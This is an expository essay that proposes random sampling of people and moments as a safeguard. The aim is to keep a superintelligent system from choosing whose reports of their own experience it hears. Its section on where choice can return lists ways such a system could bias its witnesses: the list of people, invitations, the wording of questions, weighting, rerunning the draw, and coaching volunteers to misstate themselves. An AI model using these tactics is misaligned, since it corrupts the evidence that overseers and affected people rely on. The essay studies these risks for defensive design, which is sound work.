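# Random sampling of human experiencers so that a superintelligence cannot choose whose reports count

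## The problem of a system that picks its own witnesses

Random sampling of human experiencers is a possible safeguard for an AI system that uses people's reports of their experiences to decide what to do. It is meant to keep this system, called the consuming system, from choosing whose reports it hears. An experiencer is a conscious being whose life goes well or badly from its own point of view, though here the word covers only humans. A person's report of what an experience is or was like for them is called experiential testimony. The safeguard combines two existing methods. Sortition, which means choosing people for a public role by lot, determines who reports. Experience sampling, in which researchers ask people at random moments of ordinary life what they are experiencing just then, determines which parts of their lives they report on.

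Suppose a very capable system has the task of finding out whether people are flourishing. It may ask any 1,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people, and it chooses contented ones. They all answer truthfully, the system passes on every answer unaltered, and the score is 1,000 out of 1,000. This score is no evidence that humanity is flourishing, because the system would have got the same result in almost any world, whether people were mostly thriving or suffering. Even if only one person in a million were content, the system would have about 8,000 contented people to choose from.

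A system can pick a biased set of witnesses without scheming. One that earns credit for high reported flourishing has a motive to pick contented people, but one that only looks for cheap and willing respondents may end up with much the same list. Human developers already do something similar. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) point out in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that the people whose ratings train chatbots are typically a convenience sample, with some groups heavily over-represented.

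Hand-picked evidence can still be useful, though. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees *n* random observations with one who sees the *n* highest out of a larger number *k*. Each observation is an unknown quantity plus random noise. When the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the picked observations inform the evaluator better than random ones would, and as *k* grows without limit they reveal the unknown quantity completely. With exponential noise, which has a fatter upper tail, picking makes the evidence less informative. The benefit under normal noise depends on strong assumptions. The evaluator has to know the shape of the noise and how heavily the other party selected, and any change in the unknown quantity has to shift every observation by the same amount. Human welfare may not change so uniformly. Life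 can get much worse for a billion people while the happiest thousand notice nothing. If the survey scale stops at 10, the top thousand answers would all be 10s, which removes any information that was left.

There is also a serious case for letting an AI choose whom to ask. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, simulated an agent that learns what is valuable by putting comparisons to "teachers". In one version the agent picked the teacher; in the other, chance did. On a set of 20 simulated problems about recommending research conferences, the agent that picked earned more reward, and the agent with random teachers typically failed to find the best option. But all the teachers in this model share one utility function *U*, which gives the true value of each item. A teacher with reliability β prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability

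exp(β*U*(*i*)) / [exp(β*U*(*i*)) + exp(β*U*(*j*))].

Switching teachers therefore changes how noisy the answer is (β), but not which way it leans. When the question is how each person's own life is going, each person needs a separate utility function, and the system can then choose the answer by choosing the teacher. The simulated agent also gained nothing from flattery, because its reward was the hidden utility itself. Freedman and colleagues add that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, does not let the model select its raters. The danger applies to systems that can make that selection.

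### Why a system would need human reports

A system might depend on human reports because it has no experience of its own to reason from. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could be highly effective without being conscious in the way humans are, much as Deep Blue surpassed the best chess grandmasters. A system might also depend on reports because it has a detailed model of human experience but nothing else to test it against. In a small example from Lehman's *Machine Love* (2023), a language model read text descriptions of what a simulated person did (two hours on social media, say, or writing poetry and going to therapy) and judged whether that person was flourishing. It consistently told a supportive environment from a harmful one, but it relied on its prior notions of human psychology,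 and nobody inside the simulation could object. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which aims to make human flourishing a technical target for AI, concludes that measuring a system's effect on people takes long-running studies with both self-reported and observed data. Self-reports are fallible, but they are the only kind of evidence about a life that does not start out as the system's own inference.

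### A lottery over people and a lottery over moments

If the 1,000 people in the opening case are chosen at random, contented people get in only in proportion to their numbers. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) calls the theorists' model of drawing people straight from the population unrealistic, because many will not agree to take part. Organisers instead invite a large random sample of people from a list called the sampling frame. Those who agree to take part form the pool. A selection algorithm then draws the final group, the panel, from the pool, usually under quotas that set a minimum and maximum number of members with a given characteristic. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) says the quotas are there to correct the pool, which is typically very skewed compared with the population.

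Even a randomly chosen person has good and bad hours, so a system that can choose when to ask keeps much of its control over which reports it gets. *Using Experience Sampling to link Software Repositories with Emotions and Work Well-Being* (2018) lists three rules psychologists use to time the question: after a fixed interval, after a particular kind of event, or at a randomly timed signal. Only the random signal removes this control, because the system can prepare for a fixed interval, and whoever defines the event can pick one that tends to come with a particular mood.

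Torture inspectors already follow the principle that the party under examination should not choose the witnesses. States that join the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2006) must let an international subcommittee choose which places of detention it visits and whom it interviews in private. No official may punish anyone for what they told the inspectors, "whether true or false". The treaty also requires the subcommittee to set its first programme of country visits by lot. The inspectors choose interviewees by judgement, which is reasonable as long as they have no stake in a flattering answer, but a lottery is the better method when nobody can vouch for whoever is choosing.

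### Testimony and policy advice

Citizens' assemblies, the best-known modern use of sortition, produce recommendations rather than testimony. In a hypothetical example from *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), organisers draw 100 UK citizens by lot to match the population roughly in geography, age, gender, education and home ownership. The citizens spend 60 hours considering how the UK should address the risks of AI persuasion. They hear testimony from experts, stakeholders and the authority that would otherwise decide alone, then agree on recommendations, to which the government has promised a public response. The lottery selects the people who hear the testimony, but someone else chooses who gives it. A system that consumes human reports needs a lottery to select the witnesses themselves.

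A person who says "I lie awake over the rent" is giving testimony, rather than advice such as "the government should cap rents." The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development draws a similar line for national statistics. Its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (OECD, 2025) count people's evaluations of their lives and their emotional reactions to experience as subjective well-being, but not opinions such as trust in government.

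Procedures that improve recommendations can distort reports of experience. The AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies for decisions about AI, values facilitation that helps participants "move beyond initial reactions". This helps people make recommendations, but when they report how Tuesday afternoon felt, the initial reaction is the data, and 60 hours of briefing could only interfere with it. Experts can also correct a citizen who misunderstands rent control, but they are poorly placed to tell her that she slept well. The distinction is less clear for some parts of the OECD's definition of subjective well-being, such as evaluations of a whole life and the sense that what one does is worthwhile. People may well judge those better after some thought, so randomly sampling moments suits feelings better than it suits these judgments.

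Advocates of sortition for AI governance have mostly focused on policy decisions. An opinion article in Fortune (2023) praised random selection for capturing "lived experiences" that could inform policy recommendations. DemocracyNext, an organisation that campaigns for citizens' assemblies, wants everyday people chosen by lottery to shape how companies develop and deploy AI, but says it has no active project on this. One of the AI & Democracy Foundation's arguments also applies to testimony. The foundation recommends assemblies for issues on which existing power holders have a conflict of interest, and a system that benefits from reports that people are content has such a conflict when it picks the respondents.

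No established proposal appears to combine random selection of people with random selection of moments as a constraint on an AI that acts on the reports. Anyone who wants this safeguard has to assemble it from methods designed for other purposes.

Sana and colleagues come closest. They took the raters in PRISM, a public dataset that pairs people's scores for chatbot answers with their demographics, and randomly drew a panel of 145, with quotas on seven characteristics to match US adults. They then trained small versions of the language model Llama on that panel's preferences alone and tested them against 75 principles that other researchers had elicited from a representative US panel. Models trained on the panel ranked first under six ways of combining the rankings, ahead of models trained on every rater. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the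 work, added a second dataset and found that the correction was useful but that its effect depended on the data. However, the raters were comparing chatbot answers, so their choices show which replies they liked but very little about how their lives were going. The experiment also had no adversary, since the model being trained played no part in choosing the raters.

### Where choice can return

A system that cannot openly name its witnesses may still be able to influence the result at eight points in the process.

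1. The sampling frame matters most obviously, because nobody missing from the list can ever take part. Smith, Frieling and colleagues (2025), in *Globally Inclusive Measures of Subjective Wellbeing*, found important gaps in well-being research both between and within countries, with certain populations still under-represented. Quotas do not cure a bad list. The panel that Sana and colleagues matched to US demographics included raters from several countries, because they had not filtered the raters by location.

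2. The invitation determines who on the list hears of the matter at all. A system that writes the letters can choose the language and the fee, and can send reminders to some people and not to others.

3. Consent turns the invited into the pool. If contented people accept more readily than miserable ones, the system need do nothing except leave that difference alone. Even a perfect lottery within the pool would then be a fair draw from the wrong people.

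4. The draw leaves room for choice as soon as there are quotas, since somebody decides which characteristics get one. Volunteers can also misreport their own characteristics to raise their chance of selection, a weakness that *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* treats as a design problem for the algorithm. There is a cruder method too. A system that can rerun the lottery until it likes the result has picked the panel, however random each run was.

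5. Timing stays open even with random signals if the system sets the hours in which a signal may fall. Signals between ten and noon on Saturdays can be perfectly random and still miss every night shift.

6. The wording of the question can move the answers, and so can its place in the questionnaire and the means of asking, by telephone or on a screen. The OECD therefore tells survey designers to use its questions exactly as they appear. A system that tailored the wording to each respondent would collect 1,000 answers to 1,000 different questions.

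7. Weighting comes after the answers are in. Sana and colleagues tested a second scheme that keeps every rater and multiplies each one's contribution by a weight, which depends on that rater's chance of selection under the lottery. With a published rule this corrects a lopsided pool. With a free choice of weights, a system can turn the same set of answers into any average between the lowest answer and the highest.

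8. Influence before the draw reaches people whom the lottery has not yet picked. More than a billion people already use standalone AI systems each month, by the figure that Laukkonen and colleagues cite. The torture treaty contains a mild form of the difficulty: the subcommittee tells states about its programme of visits in advance, which gives a state time to clean up. The inspectors' freedom to choose the prison and the prisoner limits what that preparation can buy. An AI that is present in everyone's daily life would not face the same limit, because it could prepare the entire sampling frame at once, and a perfectly random panel would then give honest reports of lives that the system had already altered.

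## What a random draw guarantees, by mathematical argument

Suppose for now that nobody has exploited any of those eight openings. The list covers all of humanity, everyone on it answers truthfully, and chance alone decides whom to ask. The average answer in the sample will then probably be close to the average for everybody, and a statistician can calculate how close without any prior knowledge or theory of what people are like. Statisticians call this design-based inference because it relies on how the sample is drawn.

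In this argument, each person's answer is a fixed number, and only who gets sampled is random. If three people's lives score 2, 5 and 8, the true average is 5. A fair lottery for two of them is equally likely to produce a sample average of 3.5, 5 or 6.5, and the mean of those is also 5. The mean of the possible sample averages equals the true average for any scores and any number of people, because a fair lottery puts each person in the same share of the possible samples.

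Any single draw will still have some error, typically about σ/√*n* (the standard error), where *n* is the sample size and σ, the standard deviation, measures how much people differ from one another. For a yes/no question σ cannot exceed 0.5, so a random sample of 10,000 people has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The size of the population hardly matters. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it.

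In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) attached a known failure rate to random sampling. His "confidence interval" is a range calculated from the sample by a fixed rule, and it misses the true value no more often than a rate the statistician has chosen beforehand. With 10,000 answers to a yes/no question, a range of one percentage point either side of the result misses about one time in twenty. Nobody can tell which draws give a range that misses, but the rate holds for every population. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, credits Neyman with laying the foundations of probability sampling.

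### Why a balanced panel is no substitute

A superintelligence that wanted to keep control over whose reports count might offer to choose the people itself but guarantee that they match humanity in age, sex, income and region. Statisticians in 1934 called this purposive selection, and many thought it was as good as random sampling.

Neyman's main evidence against it came from Italy, where the statisticians Gini and Galvani had to preserve a sample of the 1921 census before officials destroyed the original sheets. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample would match the national averages on seven characteristics. It did, but its averages for other characteristics often agreed poorly with the national ones. The distribution of values around the averages agreed even less well, even for the seven matched characteristics.

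Matching a sample to the population on chosen characteristics is reliable, Neyman argued, only if the thing of interest varies consistently with those characteristics, and nobody can check that without the kind of extensive enquiry the sample was supposed to replace. The problem is worse when whoever chooses the sample has a stake in the answer. There are contented people of every age, income and region, so a system could select 10,000 of them who match humanity on every listed characteristic. *Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020) gives the example of a shopper who judges a container of apples by its top layer. That works if the apples are well mixed but fails if the grocer has put the best ones on top.

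A lottery can also draw units that are too large. The Italian districts held up to a million people each, and with so few units the result depends heavily on which ones are drawn. Neyman compared this to staking £100 on one bet instead of making a hundred bets of £1. For a survey of Polish workers, he recommended drawing from 123,383 census districts of about 250 people each, and the final sample contained 1,621 of these districts. A lottery that picked one country and questioned everybody in it would give every human being the same chance of selection, but the sample would be nearly useless for describing humanity.

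### Meng's identity

Design-based inference gives no error rate for a sample that someone picked by hand. Meng's formula covers those samples as well. For any sample at all,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ.

Here *N* is the number of people in the population, *n* is the number whose answers were recorded, and σ is again the standard deviation of answers across the population. The middle term is large when the sample is a small part of the population, and falls to zero when everybody answers. The remaining term, ρ (rho), is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the population between whether a person's answer is recorded and what that answer is. It is positive if people with high answers are more likely to get into the sample, and negative if people with low answers are.

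The formula follows from algebra alone. Each person has a number *R*, which is 1 if their answer is on record and 0 if it is not. The sample average equals the population average of the product of *R* and the answer, divided by the population average of *R*, which is *n*/*N*. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of *R* and the answer, divided by *n*/*N*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*n*(*N* − *n*))/*N*, so multiplying out gives the formula. The formula does not account for inaccurate answers, so people who misreport their own lives add a separate error.

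A lottery makes ρ zero on average, because a person's chance of selection does not depend on their answer. In any one draw, the typical size of ρ is 1/√(*N* − 1), or about 0.000011 for eight billion people. It shrinks as the population grows, at the rate needed to cancel the *N* in the middle term, which is why the same sample size works for a population of any size. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of what statisticians can do without a lottery, calls this the formal sense in which a random design reduces the defect. Hand-picked and self-selected samples do not have this guarantee.

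### A system that selects 10,000 contented people

Suppose half of the world's eight billion people are content. Score each of them 1 and everyone else 0, so that the true average is 0.5 and σ is 0.5. The system picks 10,000 people, all of them content, and reports that 100% of humanity is content. The error is 50 percentage points. The middle term of the formula is √799,999, or about 894, so

ρ = 0.5 / (894 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0011.

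A correlation of 0.0011 is the highest possible here, though researchers in most fields would treat it as negligible. Meng derives this ceiling on ρ from the share of people in the sample and the share who are content. The ceiling is so low because the sample leaves out nearly all the contented people too, 3,999,990,000 of the four billion. If the system had instead questioned all four billion contented people and nobody else, the error would still be 50 points, but ρ would be 1.

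The effective sample size, meaning the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error, is a better measure of the damage. Meng's approximation for it is *n*/(*N* − *n*) divided by ρ², which comes to 1 here. The system's 10,000 witnesses therefore give an estimate about as accurate as one from a single randomly drawn person. That person is either content or not, so the estimate would be 100% or 0%, and both miss the truth by 50 points, as the system's estimate does.

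A more careful system might distort the sample only slightly, by choosing 5,200 contented people and 4,800 others. The table compares this system with a fair lottery and with the system that picks only contented people.

| How the 10,000 got in | Error | ρ | Worth in randomly drawn people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | typically 0.5 points | typically 0.000011 | 10,000 |
| System picks 52% content | 2 points | 0.000045 | 625 |
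| System picks 100% content | 50 points | 0.0011 | 1 |

An auditor who saw only the answers could not calculate ρ in any of these cases. Everyone in the sample has *R* = 1, so the sample holds no direct information about how its members differ from the people left out. The usual margin of error doesn't help either, because the textbook formula gives a margin of zero when all 10,000 answers are the same. Meng warns that more data makes us surer of wrong conclusions.

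Researchers can calculate ρ only when they know the true value from another source. Meng used election results, and *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, used official vaccination counts. There is no official count of contented people, so an auditor of the consuming system would have to verify the draw itself.

Collecting more data does little to solve this problem. A system might propose to skip the lottery and infer how people are doing from its records of a billion users. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the resulting estimate would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of 57 people.

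The election studies show that harmful values of ρ arise without scheming. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. With that defect, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on a 2024 survey of 60,000 people and found −0.0030 after allowing for turnout. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were only as accurate a sample as 19 randomly drawn people, and the 88 in Wyoming were as accurate as 17. These state figures include respondents who may not have voted, so turnout probably explains part of the loss. Still, Trump voters were underrepresented even though the pollsters had matched their respondents to American adults on characteristics such as gender and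 race, much as Gini and Galvani matched their districts.

### People a lottery misses

Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2020) write in *No Stratification Without Representation* that a lottery gives every group in the population its fair share of seats in expectation. This guarantees little to a small group. A group that makes up 1% of the population gets one seat on average on a panel of 100, but has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting none. A panel needs 299 members to have at least a 95% chance of including someone from the group.

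Random samples are much more likely to miss rarer experiences. If a condition affects one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, 99% of random samples of 10,000 people will include no one who has it. If those 8,000 people are prisoners being tortured, even an honest lottery will almost always leave all of them out.

The same arithmetic applies to sampling moments. Someone who is in pain for 1% of their waking time, roughly ten minutes a day, has a 37% chance of not being in pain at any of 100 randomly timed signals.

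### Separate lotteries for separate groups

The usual remedy is stratification, dividing the list into groups (strata) and holding a separate lottery in each. If each stratum gets seats in proportion to its size, everyone still has the same chance of selection, and any stratum large enough to earn a seat is guaranteed one.

Stratification also makes the overall average more accurate when the strata differ. Suppose 90% of people are content in one half of the world and 10% in the other. A simple random sample of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.5 points. Drawing 5,000 from each half cuts it to 0.3, because luck no longer affects how many people come from each half. A simple random sample would need nearly 28,000 people to be as accurate. Benadè and colleagues find that stratification can also greatly reduce the variation in how many seats go to a group nobody planned for, as long as that group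 correlates with the strata. Stratifying by age, for example, would probably make the number of people with arthritis vary less between draws.

*Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) shows that stratifying can make an estimate less accurate. When a population of *N* people is split into *m* strata that do not differ in what the survey measures, the variance (the square of the standard error) goes up by a factor of at least (*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*). The increase is trivial for billions of people, but splitting a pool of 200 into 50 such strata would raise the variance by about a third.

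Proportional seats may still be too few to learn much about a small group. On a panel of 1,000, a group that makes up 1% of the population gets ten seats, and a yes/no result from ten people can have a standard error of 16 points. Organisers can oversample the group by drawing 200 people from it and 800 from everyone else. Each member's chance of selection is then about 25 times an outsider's, so each member's answer counts about one twenty-fifth as much in the overall average. The standard error for the group drops to 3.5 points at most, while the standard error for the whole population rises only from about 1.6 points to 1.75.

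The guarantee holds even if people have different chances of being selected. According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), organisers only need to know each person's chance so that they can use it to weight that person's answer. They cannot do this for someone whose chance was zero, because there is no answer to weight.

Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of draws among the strata to minimise the overall error. Each stratum should get draws in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it, so places where lives differ widely should get more than their proportional share. The organisers need a decent estimate of that variation beforehand, and Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can produce a larger error than proportional sampling. He recommended proportional sampling when nobody knows in advance which characteristics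 people will want to study.

The consuming system should not supply those estimates, because it could use them to give a miserable region of 80 million people a single seat. The region's whole contribution would then depend on one person's answer. A minimum number of seats for every stratum would prevent this. Even without a minimum, the system could not bias the overall average by setting the number of draws, provided the selection chances are published and the weights match them.

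Someone also has to decide which groups become strata, because there are too many to use them all. Seven characteristics with four values each already produce 16,384 combinations, more than most panels have members. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that if each characteristic is handled separately, a panel with the right numbers of women and of young people may still have too few young women. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) gives high-income black women as another group that can be underrepresented. According to *Maximally Random Sortition*, plain stratified sampling only covers a single characteristic with exact targets, so panels with several overlapping quotas need more complex algorithms.

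Organisers can also stratify only by what the sampling frame records. A population register may list age and address, but not who is in chronic pain or afraid of their husband, and a well-meaning system would most need those people's testimony. Organisers can calculate how many seats a group needs for a given precision, but whether refugees or people with cluster headaches should have their own stratum is a moral and political decision, and a system with a stake in the answers should not make it.

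### What an average can hide

The average can hide intense suffering even when the sample is perfect. Suppose everyone on Earth rates their life 7 out of 10. Then 80 million people, 1% of humanity, drop to 0, and everyone else rises by about 0.07. The average is still 7. Better sampling would not help, because even a census of everyone would give the same average. A system that acts only on the average would have no reason to prevent the change.

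Using a different summary does help. Meng's identity and the guarantee of a random draw both apply to the average of any number calculated from each person's answer. If people are scored 1 for rating their lives at 2 or below, and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of people whose lives are going very badly. In the example that share rises from 0 to 1%, which a random sample of 10,000 would measure with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Both summaries use the same answers. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and the share counts a person who answers 0 after a divorce the same as one who answers 0 under torture.

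Picking "typical" people makes extremes harder to see. Neyman thought a survey of Bulgarian farming could give a biased estimate of how much villages vary, because its organisers favoured villages that had resembled their stratum as a whole in the previous census. A panel of typical humans would also understate how much lives vary, even if whoever chose the panel was not trying to make anyone look good.

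The very worst lives are even harder to measure. Estimating the share of people below a threshold doesn't help if the sample includes nobody below it, and the lowest score in a sample is a poor guide to the lowest score in the world. Meng notes that nobody has yet settled how to define a data defect measure for a population's minimum or maximum. Finding the worst cases takes a deliberate search alongside the lottery, such as the torture inspectors' visits to places of detention, and the system that uses the reports should not influence where the searchers go.

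## Algorithms for drawing a panel by lot

The error rates above hold only if everyone the lottery picks takes part, and nobody can force people to describe their lives. Because many people refuse, organisers of citizens' assemblies run the lottery in two stages, first to choose whom to invite and then to choose the panel from the volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that usually only 2 to 5% of invited people volunteer.

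### Invitations, volunteers and quotas

Suppose half the population has a university degree, but graduates volunteer more readily, so the pool holds 70 graduates and 30 others. A plain lottery for ten seats would give graduates seven on average. Quotas of five seats for each group prevent this but make individual chances unequal. A graduate has a 5/70 (7.1%) chance of being drawn, while anyone else in the pool has a 5/30 (16.7%) chance.

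These unequal chances make up for the unequal willingness to volunteer. If the organisers invited 1,000 graduates and 1,000 others, 7% of the graduates and 3% of the others volunteered. Multiplying these rates by the chances in the draw shows that everyone invited had a 0.5% chance of ending up on the panel, so the ten answers can count equally. Weighting them by the second draw alone would wrongly restore the 70:30 split of the pool.

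This works only for group averages, though. The 30 non-graduates who volunteered stand in for 970 who did not, and if the 970 are lonelier or more exhausted than the volunteers, no algorithm that selects from the pool can correct the difference. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* tried to reconcile quotas with equal chances for everyone, but several of its authors later called its assumptions incompatible with current practice.

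*Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a population in which 18% are not very concerned about climate change, and a panel of 100 with a quota of 16 to 20 such people. An algorithm can meet this quota by seating exactly 16 every time. A system could therefore deliberately limit a group's input by keeping the group at the bottom of its range in every draw, without breaking a rule. The brief suggests also requiring that the panels the algorithm might draw contain 18 of these people on average.

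### Raising the lowest chance

The ten real assemblies that Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues studied had quotas on four to eight characteristics. With so many quotas, it can be hard to find even one panel that satisfies them all. Older algorithms fill the seats one by one, picking at random among volunteers who look unlikely to cause a quota violation later. This usually produces a valid panel, but it doesn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

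The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used one such algorithm, called Legacy. In the largest of the ten pools, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats. With equal chances, each would have had a 6.4% chance of selection, but Flanigan and colleagues found that Legacy gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. People with many characteristics that are overrepresented in the pool lose out. Much the same kinds of people volunteer each time, so they would probably lose out in one assembly after another. If witnesses were chosen this way, a panel would rarely include reports from people like them.

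The replacement, Leximin, makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as the quotas allow. It then raises the second-lowest as far as possible without reducing the lowest, and continues upwards. It cannot do this by listing every valid panel, since even the pool of 70 graduates and 30 others allows 1.7 trillion of them. Instead it uses a technique called column generation:

1. Start with a handful of valid panels.
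2. Find the probabilities of drawing each of these panels that make the volunteers' chances as fair as possible.
3. Search for the valid panel that would improve fairness most, typically one with people whose chances are still low.
4. Add it and go back to step 2. When no new panel would help, the collection is provably as fair as any could be.

A small collection of panels is enough. In the example, 42 panels can include each graduate three times and everyone else seven times. If all 42 panels are equally likely to be drawn, each graduate has a 1 in 14 chance of being selected (about 7.1%), and each of the others has a 1 in 6 chance (about 16.7%).

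In the pool of 1,727 volunteers, Leximin raised the lowest chance of selection from at most 0.03% to 2.6%, and took 67 minutes to run on an ordinary computer. Across the ten pools, the volunteer least likely to be chosen under Leximin had between 26% and 65% of the chance they would have had if everyone's chances were equal. The Sortition Foundation adopted the algorithm and had used it for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

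### Volunteers who lie about themselves

Quotas mostly rely on what volunteers say about themselves, so volunteers can improve their chances by lying. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a climate panel with eight seats for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8/96 chance of being chosen, or about 8%. One who claims to be less concerned has a 2/5 chance, or 40%, and, if chosen, takes a seat meant for someone who is less concerned.

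No algorithm that corrects a skewed pool can remove this incentive entirely. A system that uses the panel's reports could exploit it without interfering with the draw, by advising contented volunteers on what to put on the form.

Leximin makes the problem much worse. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues prove this with an unusual pool, and a small version shows why. A panel of ten must have five men and five women, and five people under 50 and five over. The pool contains 50 older men, 50 younger women, 200 younger men and no older women. The five seats for older people must all go to men, which fills the men's quota, so the younger men have no chance of being selected.

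Now one younger man registers as an older woman. Every panel that includes him has room for exactly one other younger man, and no other panel has room for any. Leximin therefore puts him on every panel, raising his chance of selection from 0 to 100%, because only this gives the remaining 199 younger men the highest possible chance. In the worst case, a coordinated group of liars can win its side one extra seat per member, up to nearly half the panel.

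The Minimax algorithm makes the highest chance of being selected from the pool as low as possible. It would give the liar only a 9.8% chance, but it would leave the other younger men with 0.05% each, because it sets no limit on how low a chance can fall. A nearly identical method left at least one volunteer with no chance in each of the eight real pools that Flanigan and colleagues tested.

Goldilocks, which *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* introduced in 2024, controls both ends. It picks the chances that minimise

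max(π)/avg(π) + γ × avg(π)/min(π),

where π is the list of all volunteers' chances and max, avg and min are the highest, average and lowest of them. The first term grows when somebody's chance is far above average, and the second when somebody's is far below it. The number γ (gamma) sets how much the low end matters relative to the high end, and is usually 1.

The table compares the algorithms on the pool in which one volunteer falsely claims to be an older woman. The last column is for a pool with ten times as many volunteers but still only one liar. The last row is for a method that the next part explains.

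| Algorithm | The liar | Each other younger man | Each older man or younger woman | The liar, in a pool of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 0.50% | 8.0% | 100% |
| Minimax | 9.8% | 0.05% | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| Goldilocks (γ = 1) | 47% | 0.24% | 9.1% | 15% |
| Maximum entropy | 70% | 0.35% | 8.6% | 17% |

This pool is contrived, and organisers who noticed that 200 volunteers had no chance would presumably relax a quota. But Leximin also did badly in the real pools, even when volunteers lied about only one characteristic. It was also vulnerable to volunteers who claimed the most underrepresented value for every characteristic, which requires no knowledge of the algorithm. Enlarging the pool did not solve the problem. Goldilocks does much better on real data than in the table. In most real pools, it nearly matched both Leximin's lowest chance and Minimax's highest chance.

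Organisers can reduce the gains from lying by recruiting more volunteers or by dropping quotas on the most skewed characteristics. They could also take volunteers' characteristics from the sampling frame, where it records them, instead of from the form.

### Choosing among all valid panels

Giving each person a fair chance of selection does not determine which people sit together, and a hostile system could exploit this. Suppose that ten volunteers in the earlier pool of 70 graduates and 30 others are miserable, seven of them graduates. A fair draw seats one miserable person per panel on average. Whoever compiles the 42 panels can put six miserable people on each of seven panels and none on the other 35.

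Every volunteer still has exactly the right chance of being selected, and the average over all 42 panels is still correct. But only one panel will be drawn, and there is an 83% chance that nobody on it will be miserable. If all 1.7 trillion valid panels were equally likely, that chance would be 33%.

*Maximally Random Sortition*, which Gabriel de Azevedo and Paul Gölz published in April 2026, describes a lottery that makes all valid panels equally likely. It is called maximum-entropy sortition because entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a draw is, is highest when every option has the same probability. One way to run it is to draw the right number of volunteers by plain lottery, check the quotas, and start again if the panel fails. About one attempt in ten would pass in the small pool, but this procedure would take far too long for a typical medium-sized assembly, which has 20 to 30 quotas.

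The algorithm gets the same result by counting. It goes through the volunteers one at a time and keeps a tally of the seats it has filled. For each person, it counts the valid panels it could still complete and includes the person with a probability equal to the fraction of those panels that contain them. For the first graduate in the small pool, that probability is 7.1%. When counting under all the quotas would take too much memory, the algorithm counts under some of them and checks each panel it draws against the rest.

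De Azevedo and Gölz tested this method on 86 real selection problems and could draw a panel in 78 of them. The computer ran out of time on the other eight, all of which had quotas on at least eight characteristics. For the pool of 1,727 people, counting took about ten minutes, drawing a panel took another six, and the computation used up to 50 gigabytes of memory.

The method also better represents groups that nobody planned for. The researchers removed one characteristic's quotas at a time and checked how often the panels happened to satisfy them anyway. Column generation often had no chance of doing so, because its small collection contained no panel that met the removed quotas. This matters for testimony because nobody can list in advance every kind of experience a system ought to hear about, so a method that permanently excludes some mixtures of people is risky even if its designers meant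 well.

Its weakness is that it gives some people very little chance of selection. Across 47 pools, the median lowest chance was 0.8%, compared with 5.2% for Leximin and 5.0% for Goldilocks. A variant, FairMaxEntropy, takes its target chances from one of those two algorithms and makes the draw as unpredictable as those chances permit. It could handle 48 of the 86 problems with Leximin's chances and 43 with Goldilocks's. Where it is feasible, FairMaxEntropy with Goldilocks's chances looks like the best choice for a panel whose audience has a stake in the answers, because it limits the gains from lying and leaves whoever runs the software almost nothing to decide.

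De Azevedo and Gölz add that an unpredictable panel is harder to bribe. Their figures suggest two limits. Under each of the four algorithms they compared, at least half of the 47 pools contained a volunteer who was practically certain of a seat. That can happen when a quota calls for two people from a group and only two have volunteered. Anyone who knows the pool and the quotas can identify these volunteers. Unpredictability also helps only against an adversary who cannot approach everyone. A briber with a limited budget has to guess which 110 of the 1,727 volunteers will be selected, but an AI that already talks to all of them does not.

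Researchers designed these algorithms for panels small enough to meet in one room. The ten panels in the Leximin tests had between 20 and 170 seats. Witnesses who only report on their own lives don't need to meet, so a testimony panel could have thousands of members. On a panel of that size, chance rarely leaves a sizeable group with far too few seats, so organisers could keep fewer hard quotas and correct more of the skew by weighting. That would also guarantee seats to fewer people and reduce the reward for lying.

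### Letting outsiders check the draw

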